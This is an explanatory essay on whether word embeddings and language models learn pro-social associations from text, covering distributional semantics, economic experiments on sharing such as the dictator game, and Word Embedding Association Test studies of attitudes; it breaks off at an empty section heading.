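# Do language models absorb the social values of their speakers? Pro-social associations in text and in trained models

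## The argument from language to pro-social associations

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a corpus, a large body of writing that people mostly produced for other purposes. It learns more than grammar and facts from this writing. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes word statistics that reproduce human stereotypes about race, gender and age, and researchers have tried, with partial success, to remove them.

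Some researchers argue that models also learn more welcome associations through the same process. People mostly approve of pro-social acts, meaning acts that benefit others, such as sharing, helping or thanking. Their writing reflects this approval, so a model trained on it will place those acts close to words of praise. This supposed tendency is usually called a "pro-social bias", where "bias" means only a lean in one direction.

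Izzidien (2021), in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*, made the argument for single verbs, aiming to build a program that could mark a verb as fair or unfair without learning from human-labelled examples. Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, extended the argument to sentences and stated it most fully. Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, repeated it for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The three versions share four steps.

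1. People favour pro-social acts.
2. Their language shows it: they write about helpful acts with praise and about hurtful acts with blame.
3. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a computer, record which words occur together.
4. So fair acts come to lie nearer to responsibility, benefit, joy and reward than to irresponsibility, harm, sadness and punishment.

Izzidien bases step 1 on evolution, arguing that humans survive by cooperating and so have acquired a sense that they ought to help and ought not to harm. To the objection that people also wage war and act cruelly, Izzidien replies that even a Machiavellian who thinks harming others is justified would not want to be harmed. This is plausible, but it shows only how people like to be treated, which is a weaker claim than that they like doing good. The weaker claim may be enough, because step 2 concerns what people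 write, and thieves who all denounced theft in print would leave much the same text as honest people. If step 4 is true, it is therefore evidence of what people approve of in print, but little evidence of how they act.

Defenders of step 2 admit that it has limits. They say the corpus has to reflect everyday life, since fantasy novels may describe societies with quite different rules. Izzidien and colleagues also grant that if some texts called it responsible to hurt a person because of skin colour, that judgement could end up in the vectors.

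The 2022 paper proposes step 4 as a hypothesis, while Fitz states it as a consequence of the earlier steps and calls it a basis for a "moral compass" inside the model. Fitz also claims that these representations determine how a model behaves, which is not part of the four steps. The broader idea is still current. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn from their training text a separation between moral concepts that resembles the one in human judgements.

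### How text becomes numbers

Step 3 rests on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists proposed it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard described in similar ways, will guess that it is a leafy green.

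A computer can make the same guess by counting, for each word in the corpus, how often every other word appears within, say, four words on either side. Each word's row of counts is a vector, and a vector that represents a word is called an embedding. In counts from Wikipedia, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times.

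Such rows are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe instead produce short rows, or vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Word2vec starts with random vectors and works through the corpus. Each time "apricot" appears next to "jam", it moves their vectors closer together and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few words drawn at random. GloVe works from the co-occurrence counts of the whole corpus.

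The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides this sum by the vectors' lengths, since frequent words have large counts and would otherwise look similar to everything. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and -1 that they point in opposite directions. Vectors of raw counts cannot have a cosine below 0 because counts are never negative, but word2vec and GloVe vectors can have negative entries and therefore negative cosines.

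Suppose only two context words, "glad" and "angry", matter in a tiny corpus. The counts in the first two columns are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Word | Near "glad" | Near "angry" | Cosine with "reward" | Cosine with "punishment" | Score on reward minus punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thank | 8 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| slur | 1 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.99 | -0.62 |
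| reward | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| punishment | 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.00 | -0.51 |

For "thank" and "reward", the products add up to 8 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 74. The lengths are √68 and √82, and dividing 74 by their product, about 74.7, gives 0.99. "Thank" is therefore much nearer to "reward" than to "punishment", and the reverse is true of "slur", as step 4 predicts.

The table does not show that "thank" and "reward" ever appeared in the same sentence, only that they appear near similar words. Izzidien's own illustration is that "slur" tends to appear beside words for sanction and pain, but two words can have a high cosine without appearing together, as long as they share neighbours. Opposites share neighbours too. People call a minister responsible or irresponsible in otherwise identical sentences, and when Izzidien and colleagues compared those two adjectives in one of their models, the cosine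 was 0.55, well above zero. The problem does not disappear in larger models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested word pairs without context in Pythia, a family of open models, and found a modest difference between synonyms and antonyms at the first layer and none after it.

Difference vectors are the usual remedy. Subtracting the embedding of "punishment" from that of "reward" removes what the two have in common (both are nouns, and both name something an authority hands out) and keeps the contrast. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) notes that subtraction also cancels a large component shared by almost all embeddings in a model, which would otherwise dominate comparisons between single words.

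In the toy corpus the difference is (9, 1) - (2, 8) = (7, -7). A word's score is its cosine with that vector, which is 0.51 for "thank" and -0.62 for "slur". The plain cosines were all positive, so the reader had to compare them in pairs, but this scale puts the two words on opposite sides of zero. A word with counts of (5, 5) would score 0. The "fairness vector" of Izzidien and colleagues is the sum of several such differences, including responsible minus irresponsible and rewarded minus punished.

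A single pair of words can have quirks, so a careful study averages several pairs. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel or foolish to wise, from ten pairs of opposites. They placed 301 words on the scales and compared their positions with ratings from a survey of Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so difference vectors do track how people rate words, though only loosely on some scales.

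### A rival reading: pleasant and unpleasant

The toy example also shows how the argument could go wrong. Its two columns count "glad" and "angry", and "sunshine" could easily have the same counts as "thank", (8, 2), and so get the same score. More generally, the vectors may record only valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is), whether or not anyone is to blame. This is the main rival reading of step 4. If it is right, "earthquake" and "swindle" would both score as unpleasant, and the apparent approval of fair acts would reflect only their pleasantness.

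The best recent support for this reading comes from the same 28 scales. Kozlowski and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The strongest component ran from bad to good in every size of Google's Gemma-3 model that they tried, but the first three components together accounted for only 40 to 55% of the variation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) provides some evidence against a pure valence reading. It looked for separate directions for moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and the average cosine between them was about 0.22 to 0.27. If these directions reflected only valence, they should be much closer together. However, texts about authority also differ in topic from texts about care, and topic alone might keep some directions apart.

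### What a language model adds to a table of vectors

Izzidien's verb vectors came from GloVe and word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, or vector. This limits their use for judging acts. Izzidien points out that "killed" has the same vector whether a man killed a taxi driver or the weeds in his garden.

A modern language model contains such a table as its first part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* describes these first embeddings as in effect the model's lexicon, though they stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then passes the vectors through many layers, each of which recomputes every vector using the words around it, so the two killings end up with different vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues studied only the first table, which has the advantage of being the same for every input but the drawback of not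 reflecting context. The sentence encoders in the 2022 paper are somewhere between such a table and a full language model, because they use a network to turn a whole sentence into one vector but don't generate text.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. After "so long and thanks for", it gives a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". It can write pages of text by repeatedly choosing a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a villain's speech, a good prediction is more villainous speech. But the model may well need to associate cruelty with blame to write a convincing villain.

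Companies rarely offer the public a base model without post-training, which is further training that turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages: instruction tuning on examples of requests and answers, preference alignment on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics. Developers choose the material for these stages, so when a chat assistant recommends sharing, the recommendation may come more from a few thousand chosen examples than from the values of people who wrote on the web.

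### Three things called "pro-social bias"

"Pro-social associations" can refer to three things that are easy to confuse. Positivity bias is the finding that positive words outnumber negative ones in a corpus or vocabulary. An evaluative association is how close the words for an act are to words of praise or blame in a model's embeddings. A pro-social disposition is a model's tendency to choose or recommend pro-social acts.

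A positivity bias, an evaluative association and a disposition can each exist without the others. Suppose a sales firm's internal newsletter is full of "great", "win" and "congratulations", all for staff who talked pensioners into contracts they did not need. A word count would show a strong positivity bias, but in vectors built from the newsletter, words for misleading a customer would be close to words of praise. An archive of court reports has a grim vocabulary, but "robbed" appears near "guilty" and "rescued" near "commended", so it has the evaluative association without the positivity bias. A table of vectors from either source has no disposition, because it never chooses anything.

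A model could have a pro-social disposition without pro-social associations. Suppose a model learned from forum posts whose writers despise anyone who shares, and its developers then trained it further, rewarding it only for splitting the sum in half whenever someone asks it to divide money. It would make the pro-social choice every time, but its word vectors might still place "sharing" close to "contempt".

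If the four steps are sound, they establish an evaluative association. They require praise and blame to be attached to the right acts, not a majority of positive words. But they do not establish a disposition to behave pro-socially, so Fitz's added claim about behaviour does not follow from them. A model may accurately represent the difference between fair and unfair acts and use that representation to produce either.

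Different steps therefore need different evidence. Step 1 is about people, and psychologists have tested it mainly with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Counts of friendly and hostile writing, together with facts about who wrote it, bear only on step 2. Comparisons of word statistics with attitudes that psychologists have measured in people test steps 2 and 3. Attempts to sort fair verbs and sentences from unfair ones test both step 4 and the valence reading, as do searches for a line in a model's embeddings that runs from wrong to right. Fitz's claim about behaviour needs evidence of what models choose and recommend.

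## Experiments on why people share, and what they say about fairness

Psychologists and economists have tested step 1 of the argument, that people favour pro-social acts, mostly by giving people money and watching how much of it they share. These experiments provide evidence that people lean towards fairness. Before building any vectors, Izzidien and colleagues also reviewed this literature to find out which considerations lead people to act fairly, and they turned the answers into the five scales that add up to their fairness vector.

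### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In a dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives a sum of money, say $10, to divide with a recipient. The dictator can keep all of it because the recipient can't retaliate. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. An entirely selfish player might still offer $4 out of $10 in the ultimatum game, for fear that the recipient would reject a smaller offer. A selfish dictator has no such fear and will keep everything, so anything a dictator gives needs an explanation other than fear of rejection.

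In *Dictator games*, a meta-analysis, Engel (2011) pooled the results of 25 years of experiments, with 20,813 observations. He found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money, so those who gave anything gave about 44% on average, not far short of an equal split. For the ultimatum game, a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) put the average offer at 40%. Much of the generosity in the ultimatum game thus remains when nobody can reject the offer, though the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

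Pooling also let Engel estimate influences that few experimenters had set out to test, because laboratories differed in features that each held constant. Apart from the dictator's age, the recipient's need and legitimacy (roughly, whether the recipient deserves the money) increased giving most. Traub, Schwaninger and colleagues tested need directly and classified 139 of 246 dictators, or 57%, as sensitive to it. Dictators in that study also gave more when information about the recipient's income supported a request.

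Ideas about who deserves money can also work against people in need. Izzidien and colleagues cite a finding that people who have earned the money they can share do not give more of it to needier recipients, because they feel entitled to keep it.

Izzidien and colleagues also seem to misreport numbers from Ortmann and Zhang's (2013) reanalysis of Engel's data. They give "effect sizes" of 1 for four studies of deserving recipients and under 0.2 for studies in which the recipient had earned the money. But Ortmann and Zhang were calculating statistical power, the probability that a study would detect an effect if it were as large as in Engel's pool. If the numbers are power, the 1 means that those four studies were big enough to be nearly certain of detecting an effect that large, not that deservingness has a huge effect. The studies of recipients who had earned the money would have missed an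 effect that large at least four times in five. The evidence therefore looks solid for deserving recipients but thin for those who had earned their share.

### Experiments that vary responsibility

Izzidien and colleagues call responsibility the principal factor, which is distinct from need and legitimacy. They connect these concepts with an argument from legal philosophy that if one person has a right to something, someone else has a responsibility to respect that right. For example, "he worked for it" expresses a right, and "he relies on you" expresses a responsibility. The argument is a reasonable interpretation of Engel's result, but it is not direct evidence. For that, they turn to experiments that vary responsibility itself.

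Brañas-Garza (2007) added a sentence to the instructions telling dictators that the recipient relied on them, and selfish behaviour almost vanished. Van Dijk and Vermunt (2000) asked players how strongly they felt that they ought to share the money fairly. Dictators felt this more strongly than people making ultimatum offers, apparently because the recipient was powerless. Yet dictators generally give less, so a stronger sense of obligation can evidently go with a smaller gift.

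Other experimenters vary who controls the outcome. *Responsibility* (Cryder and Loewenstein, 2012) describes a modified dictator game and an experiment on charitable giving. In both, people gave significantly more when they alone were responsible for a recipient than when others might share the responsibility. *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021), an early version of the 2022 paper, reports that sole responsibility raised the chance of giving by a factor of 3.03 among 80 people.

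The factor of 3.03 appears to be a ratio of odds (the probability of giving divided by the probability of not giving), so it does not mean that solely responsible dictators were three times as likely to give. Suppose that 64% of them gave something, as in Engel's pool, and that each group had 40 people. If 3.03 is a ratio of odds, about 37% of the other dictators gave, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far two groups differ beyond what chance would produce, would be about 5.8. If it is a ratio of probabilities, only 21% of the others gave, and the statistic would be about 15. Izzidien and Stillwell report 5.58, which fits a ratio of odds. The effect is still substantial on that reading, but with only 80 people, the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

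Cryder and Loewenstein argue that people share much more in the laboratory than in ordinary life because the dictator game makes a single dictator responsible for each recipient, while people outside the laboratory can usually share that responsibility with others. This supports the claim that responsibility matters, but it weakens the case for a general human tendency to share, because it attributes part of Engel's 28.3% to the design of the game.

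People may also give less simply because others share the responsibility. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, people were less likely to call for help during an epileptic seizure if they believed that others had also witnessed it. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders* points out that such an emergency needs only one helper, so each witness can reasonably hope that someone else will act. In *The bystander effect in an N-person dictator game*, Panchanathan, Frankenhuis and Silk instead made every extra contribution help the recipient. Dictators still gave less when there were more of them, and recipients ended up with less in total. The effect remained when dictators knew what the others would do, so uncertainty about the others cannot fully explain it.

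People are also more willing to harm others when they act together. In the experiments in *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017), one or two senders chose messages that could hurt a receiver, and pairs behaved more antisocially than single senders. This was true of both dishonest messages and honest but unfavourable ones. Behnk and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to diffusion of responsibility, because their design rules out the competing explanations.

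### Delegation and blame

People can also avoid responsibility by handing the decision to somebody else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much to share or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Apparently, people who would have felt bad about keeping all the money could accept having an agent keep it for them.

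Delegation does not always have this effect. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let people choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps people who mind being selfish delegate, leaving those who don't mind to decide and take the money. In that case, experimenters who compare deciding with delegating are partly comparing different kinds of people.

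*Shifting the Blame*, by Bartling and Fischbacher, comes closest to measuring blame. Its experiment has four players, a dictator, a delegate and two receivers. The fair allocation gives each player 5 points, and the unfair one gives the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator can choose either allocation or leave the choice to the delegate. Afterwards the receivers can punish the dictator, the delegate or both. When a delegate chose the unfair allocation, receivers punished the delegate and largely spared the dictator.

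Bartling and Fischbacher then tried to predict the punishments from each player's responsibility, measured by how much that player's choice raised the probability of the unfair outcome. This measure predicted punishment better than measures of inequality aversion (dislike of unequal outcomes) or reciprocity (repaying kindness and unkindness). The receivers cared about who had caused the unfair split as well as how little they got.

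But receivers do not always assign blame so sensibly. In Oexl and Grossman's (2013) *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, delegating guaranteed an unfair split, so by Bartling and Fischbacher's measure a dictator who delegated should bear all the responsibility for it. Receivers nevertheless punished these dictators less than those who chose selfishly themselves. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair allocation. Where there was room for shifting blame, receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily when the spokesperson made the announcement. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokesperson's style of delivery.

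These studies are good evidence that people give more when the outcome depends on them alone, and that they punish the person they hold responsible for an unfair split. They are much weaker evidence for placing "responsible" at the fair end of a scale and "irresponsible" at the other, as Izzidien and colleagues do. In the experiments, being responsible means having control over what happens, so a dictator who keeps all $10 is fully responsible. In everyday language, people who call an act "responsible" are usually praising it as sensible or dutiful, and the same dictator can be irresponsible in that sense. Experiments on control can't show which of these meanings the word vectors reflect.

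### How the experiments became five factors

Izzidien and colleagues add four "contingent" factors that people must consider before they can judge whether someone acted responsibly: benefit or harm to the recipient, benefit or harm to the wider public, joy or pain, and reward or punishment. They later phrased responsibility and each of these factors as a pair of opposite sentences and converted each pair into a difference vector.

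The five factors have very unequal support. Izzidien and colleagues discuss responsibility over several pages but cover the other four in a single list, which they introduce with the word "intuitively". They report no effect sizes for those four, and no experiment that varied all five together to measure how much each contributes.

| Factor | Support in the 2022 paper | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
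| Responsibility | Many experiments, including those of Cryder and Loewenstein, Hamman and colleagues, and Bartling and Fischbacher | Strong for control over an outcome, weak for "responsible" as praise |
| Benefit or harm to the recipient | Four citations | Moderate, since Engel's result on need also bears on it |
| Benefit or harm to the public | Three citations | Weak |
| Joy or pain | Four citations, including one on reward activity in the brain | Weak as an explanation of giving |
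| Reward or punishment | Seven citations, for settings outside the standard dictator game | Good evidence that people punish unfairness, little that this explains giving |

Reward and punishment are an odd factor to include, since researchers use the dictator game because it removes punishment. Izzidien and colleagues acknowledge this by placing the factor "outside" the game. It also overlaps with responsibility, because Bartling and Fischbacher found that punishment follows responsibility fairly closely. The five factors are therefore not independent discoveries about fairness. A sensible person could have written much the same list without reading any experiments. That does not make the list wrong, but it does mean that the literature gives it less authority than the length of the review suggests.

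### Evidence against a general wish to share

Small changes to the dictator game have produced the strongest evidence against the idea that people like to share. List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator a further $5. When dictators could give some of the extra $5 but not take anything, 71% gave. When they could also take $1 from the other player, the share of givers fell to 35%, and when they could take up to $5, it fell to 10%. Someone who wants to give $2 purely out of generosity has no reason to change their mind because taking has become possible. Bardsley (2008) found a similar reversal and argued that giving in these games is largely an artefact of the experiment, because people who can only give or do nothing conclude that they are there to give.

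Engel's meta-analysis initially seemed to contradict this, because it found no statistically significant effect of an option to take. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found Engel's results robust with one important exception, the coding of this option. In their analysis, the option had a large and statistically significant effect. Izzidien and colleagues mention the exception in half a sentence and do not discuss what it means for the human "propensity" to share.

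Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) showed that people also give less when they can avoid knowing how their choice affects the other person. Dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player, or $5 for each. When they could see these payoffs, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to see the other player's for free. About 44% did not click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, well under half of dictators chose the equal split. Many dictators in the first version had apparently been fair because they could not claim ignorance of how their choice affected the other player.

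Chakraborty and Henkel (2024), in *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior*, suggest that uncertainty alone may affect how much people give in dictator games, because givers never know exactly how much their money is worth to somebody else. They first reproduced familiar patterns, such as favouring oneself, favouring one's own group and rewarding merit. They then found the same patterns in decisions that had no consequences for anyone else. If caution under uncertainty produces part of the usual behaviour, the size of a gift is a poor measure of how much the giver cares about fairness.

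There is also no single human level of generosity. Tisserand, Cochard and Le Gallo (2015) pooled 150 observations from seventy papers and found that dictators in industrialised countries gave significantly less. Engel also found that people give less in more developed countries. *Social preferences across different populations* contrasts this with other research in which offers in both games were higher where people depended more on buying and selling, known as market integration. Developed countries usually have more market integration, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. Catherine Molho, who worked on a dictator-game experiment in 20 countries, called the evidence that generosity varies between societies "mixed" in an interview for PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity*.

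These results weaken the claim that people like doing good, but they do less to weaken the claim that people approve of it, which is all that step 2 needs. Someone who doesn't click a button because they would rather not learn that they are hurting a stranger must already think that hurting the stranger would be wrong. Likewise, it makes little sense for people to hire an agent to be selfish for them unless they recognise a norm of fairness and would rather not break it openly.

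### Brains and infants

People may enjoy fairness as well as approve of it. Tabibnia, Satpute and Lieberman (2008), in *The Sunny Side of Fairness*, scanned people's brains while they received offers in an ultimatum game. They varied both the offer and the total being split, so that they could separate the pleasure of being treated fairly from the pleasure of getting more money. For example, $5 is a fair share of $10 but a poor share of $25. People reported being happier with fair offers than with unfair offers of similar value, and fair offers produced more activity in brain regions that respond to rewards, including the ventral striatum.

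An earlier review by Tabibnia and Lieberman is one of the four citations behind the joy-or-pain factor. The experiment connects fairness with the pleasure of receiving a fair offer, so it cannot explain why a dictator gives money away. It also complicates the rival reading of step 4, that word vectors reflect only valence. If fair treatment is pleasant, people have good reason to describe it in pleasant words, which makes it harder to tell whether a vector reflects approval of an act or enjoyment of its results.

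Izzidien's case for step 1 also relies on evolution, and studies of infants seemed for a time to support the idea that children like helpers before they can speak. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. When the babies were offered the second and third characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

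A much larger replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025), found no such preference. It was part of ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same experiment. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged about five and a half to ten and a half months. Infants chose the helper 49.34% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% of infants preferred the character that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

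The replication is far better evidence than an experiment with 28 babies, but it tested only the hill scene, and infants might still show a preference in another task or at a later age. The argument about language does not depend on an innate preference, because it works equally well if people learned their approval from their parents.

### From giving to words

These experiments record sums of money, deducted points, brain activity and babies' reaches, but none of them measures which words people put next to each other when they describe a fair or an unfair act. The extra sentence in Brañas-Garza's instructions links language with sharing, but in the opposite direction to the one studied here, because the experimenter's words changed what the dictators did. Language models have also played the dictator game, but their choices are evidence of how models behave rather than of what people write.

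Punishment in Bartling and Fischbacher's game comes closest to a written judgement, because a receiver who pays to punish somebody is expressing blame. But a person can punish without saying anything, and may later describe the same split as "unfair", "greedy" or "just what I expected". A more direct test would ask dictators and receivers to write about what happened, then compare the words they used for equal and unequal splits.

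The missing link between giving and fairness also affects the choice of scales. Izzidien and colleagues looked for influences on how much people give and turned them into measures of whether an act is fair. Age also had a strong positive effect on giving in Engel's data, but they leave "old minus young" out of their fairness vector without comment, presumably because they already know that a giver's age does not make a gift fair. They must therefore have used something other than the experiments to decide which influences belong to fairness, most likely their own understanding of the word.

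## Tests of whether attitudes can be read from word statistics

Step 2 of the argument is that people's language reflects what they approve of, and step 3 is that embeddings record these attitudes. Researchers can test both steps together by measuring people's attitudes without using their writing, then checking whether vectors from a large corpus show the same attitudes. Most of these tests concern things and groups of people, such as insects or women in science, rather than acts such as sharing and stealing, so they bear more on the general principle than on fairness.

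### The Implicit Association Test and its copy for text

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. It measures how quickly people can sort words with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are much faster with the first arrangement, which psychologists take as a sign that people link flowers with pleasantness. Psychologists call this attitude "implicit" because participants never state a preference, unlike the "explicit" opinions they give in a questionnaire.

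Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced the reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of target words, X (say, 25 flowers) and Y (25 insects), and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

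A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together)

If all flowers had one score and all insects had another, d would reach its maximum of 2. To get a p-value, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the target words into two sets of equal size and count how often a random split gives a larger difference than the original one.

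In an invented example, "rose" scores 0.06, "tulip" 0.04, "moth" 0.00 and "wasp" -0.02. The flowers average 0.05 and the insects -0.01, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.032, so the effect size d is about 1.9, close to the maximum, although all four scores are tiny. Multiplying every score by ten would leave d unchanged. A large d therefore shows that the scores separate flowers from insects cleanly, but it doesn't show that writers feel strongly about either.

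### Harmless preferences, prejudices and facts

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on about 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the original psychological studies, so they could not pick words that suited their case.

| Comparison | Effect size in people (IAT) | Participants | Effect size in text (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 32 | 1.50 |
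| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 32 | 1.53 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 26 | 1.41 |
| Male names nearer to career, female names nearer to family | 0.72 | 38,797 | 1.81 |
| Male terms nearer to mathematics, female terms nearer to arts | 0.82 | 28,108 | 1.06 |

The text shows every association that people show, but the effect sizes are not comparable, because the IAT's depends on how much reaction times vary and the WEAT's on how much the association varies from word to word. So the 1.81 for careers does not mean the stereotype is more than twice as strong in text as in people.

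The same formula recovers both a harmless preference for flowers and a racial prejudice. The prejudice also appears outside the laboratory. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran their test on names from that study, the European American names were again closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50.

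The vectors also reflect facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, a job title's closeness to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. This complicates step 2, because a word's neighbours can reflect the state of the world as well as the writer's opinion. The list of unpleasant words includes "jail" and "poverty", so a journalist who writes with sympathy about poor or imprisoned African Americans may still move African American names towards the unpleasant end. Similarly, "robbery" would lie near "prison" in vectors trained on neutral news reports, so its position would reflect legal disapproval rather than the reporters' own.

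The pleasant words include "honest" and "loyal", but also "rainbow" and "diamond". The unpleasant ones include "murder" and "assault", but also "cancer" and "stink". A high score on these lists therefore can't separate moral approval from ordinary liking, and nobody thinks that flowers have behaved well. The best-known evidence for step 3 is evidence that vectors record valence, which is exactly what the rival reading of step 4 says. (Other researchers have since used the test with moral words, which belongs with the search for a right-and-wrong direction in language models.)

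*Science* published the study in 2017 under a milder title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, without the word "necessarily". Its main finding has held up in other texts. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021) built word vectors from seven sources totalling over 65 million words, including classic books, conversations between parents and children, and film and television transcripts, and found gender stereotypes in every one. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Charlesworth reports that 76% of more than 600 traits and 79% of more than 300 occupations leaned towards one gender, although not all of these associations were large. Even young children's speech contained the stereotypes. The phrase "get mommy from the kitchen" puts "mommy" near "kitchen" even though parents who say it are not expressing a view about where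 women belong.

### How far the word lists decide the result

*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends caution with the WEAT because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are spread, and identifies the shuffling test as the safeguard.

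Shuffling is only a partial safeguard, because it shows whether the division into two sets matters but not why. Word frequency is one possible reason. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, then dropped the same number of European American names at random. The remaining African American names were probably still rarer on average. If vectors partly record how common a word is, and pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, then common names will be closer to the pleasant words even if no one prefers those names, and the difference would still be significant in the shuffling test.

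The choice of attribute words matters too. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, tried several lists from a set of 13,915 words that people had rated for pleasantness. The ten most pleasant and ten most unpleasant words predicted people's attitudes poorly. Longer lists did much better, and the best version used the whole set, split into a pleasant and an unpleasant half. The most extreme words may work poorly because they are so specific. For example, people rarely use the two lowest-rated words, "pedophile" and "rapist", when writing about topics such as cats or astrology.

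Single target words can also mislead. Bhatia and Walasek's best method wrongly predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel. It also wrongly predicted a preference for old people over young people, which they attribute to relying on single, rare phrases. Each of the scales of Izzidien and colleagues comes from one pair of opposite sentences, so they are more prone to such errors than a test with 25 words on each side.

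The main reply to the critics is that other word lists often produce the same result. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used longer lists of emotional words from LIWC, a dictionary psychologists use to count words in text, and again found European American names closer to pleasant words. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a program that generates association tests automatically, so the researchers don't choose which stereotypes to look for. Crowdworkers checked tests generated from three public sets of word vectors, and the biases largely matched human stereotypes. Word frequency also doesn't easily explain the results for occupations, because there is no obvious reason why the rarity of "plumber" or "librarian" should track the percentage of women in the job so closely.

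Other results depend on the words or the corpus. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* reports no clear difference in positive and negative emotion between male and female names, whereas Charlesworth and colleagues found that women were closer to "good" and men to "bad" in their seven sources. The disagreement could be due to the texts or the word lists.

A WEAT result is therefore better evidence of the direction of an association than of its size. In Bhatia and Walasek's reanalysis of four of the original comparisons of pleasantness, the test got all four directions right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the sizes of the effects in people. (Four comparisons are very few for a correlation.)

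Researchers still disagree about how valid such measures are. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review for social psychologists, that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. But Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Associations measured stereotypes conveyed* that nobody has properly demonstrated the semantic validity of these estimates, meaning that they correspond to something people perceive when reading the texts. This missing evidence matters more for the claim that text expresses its writers' values than for a claim about models, which learn from the statistics whether or not a reader would notice them.

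### Stated and unstated attitudes

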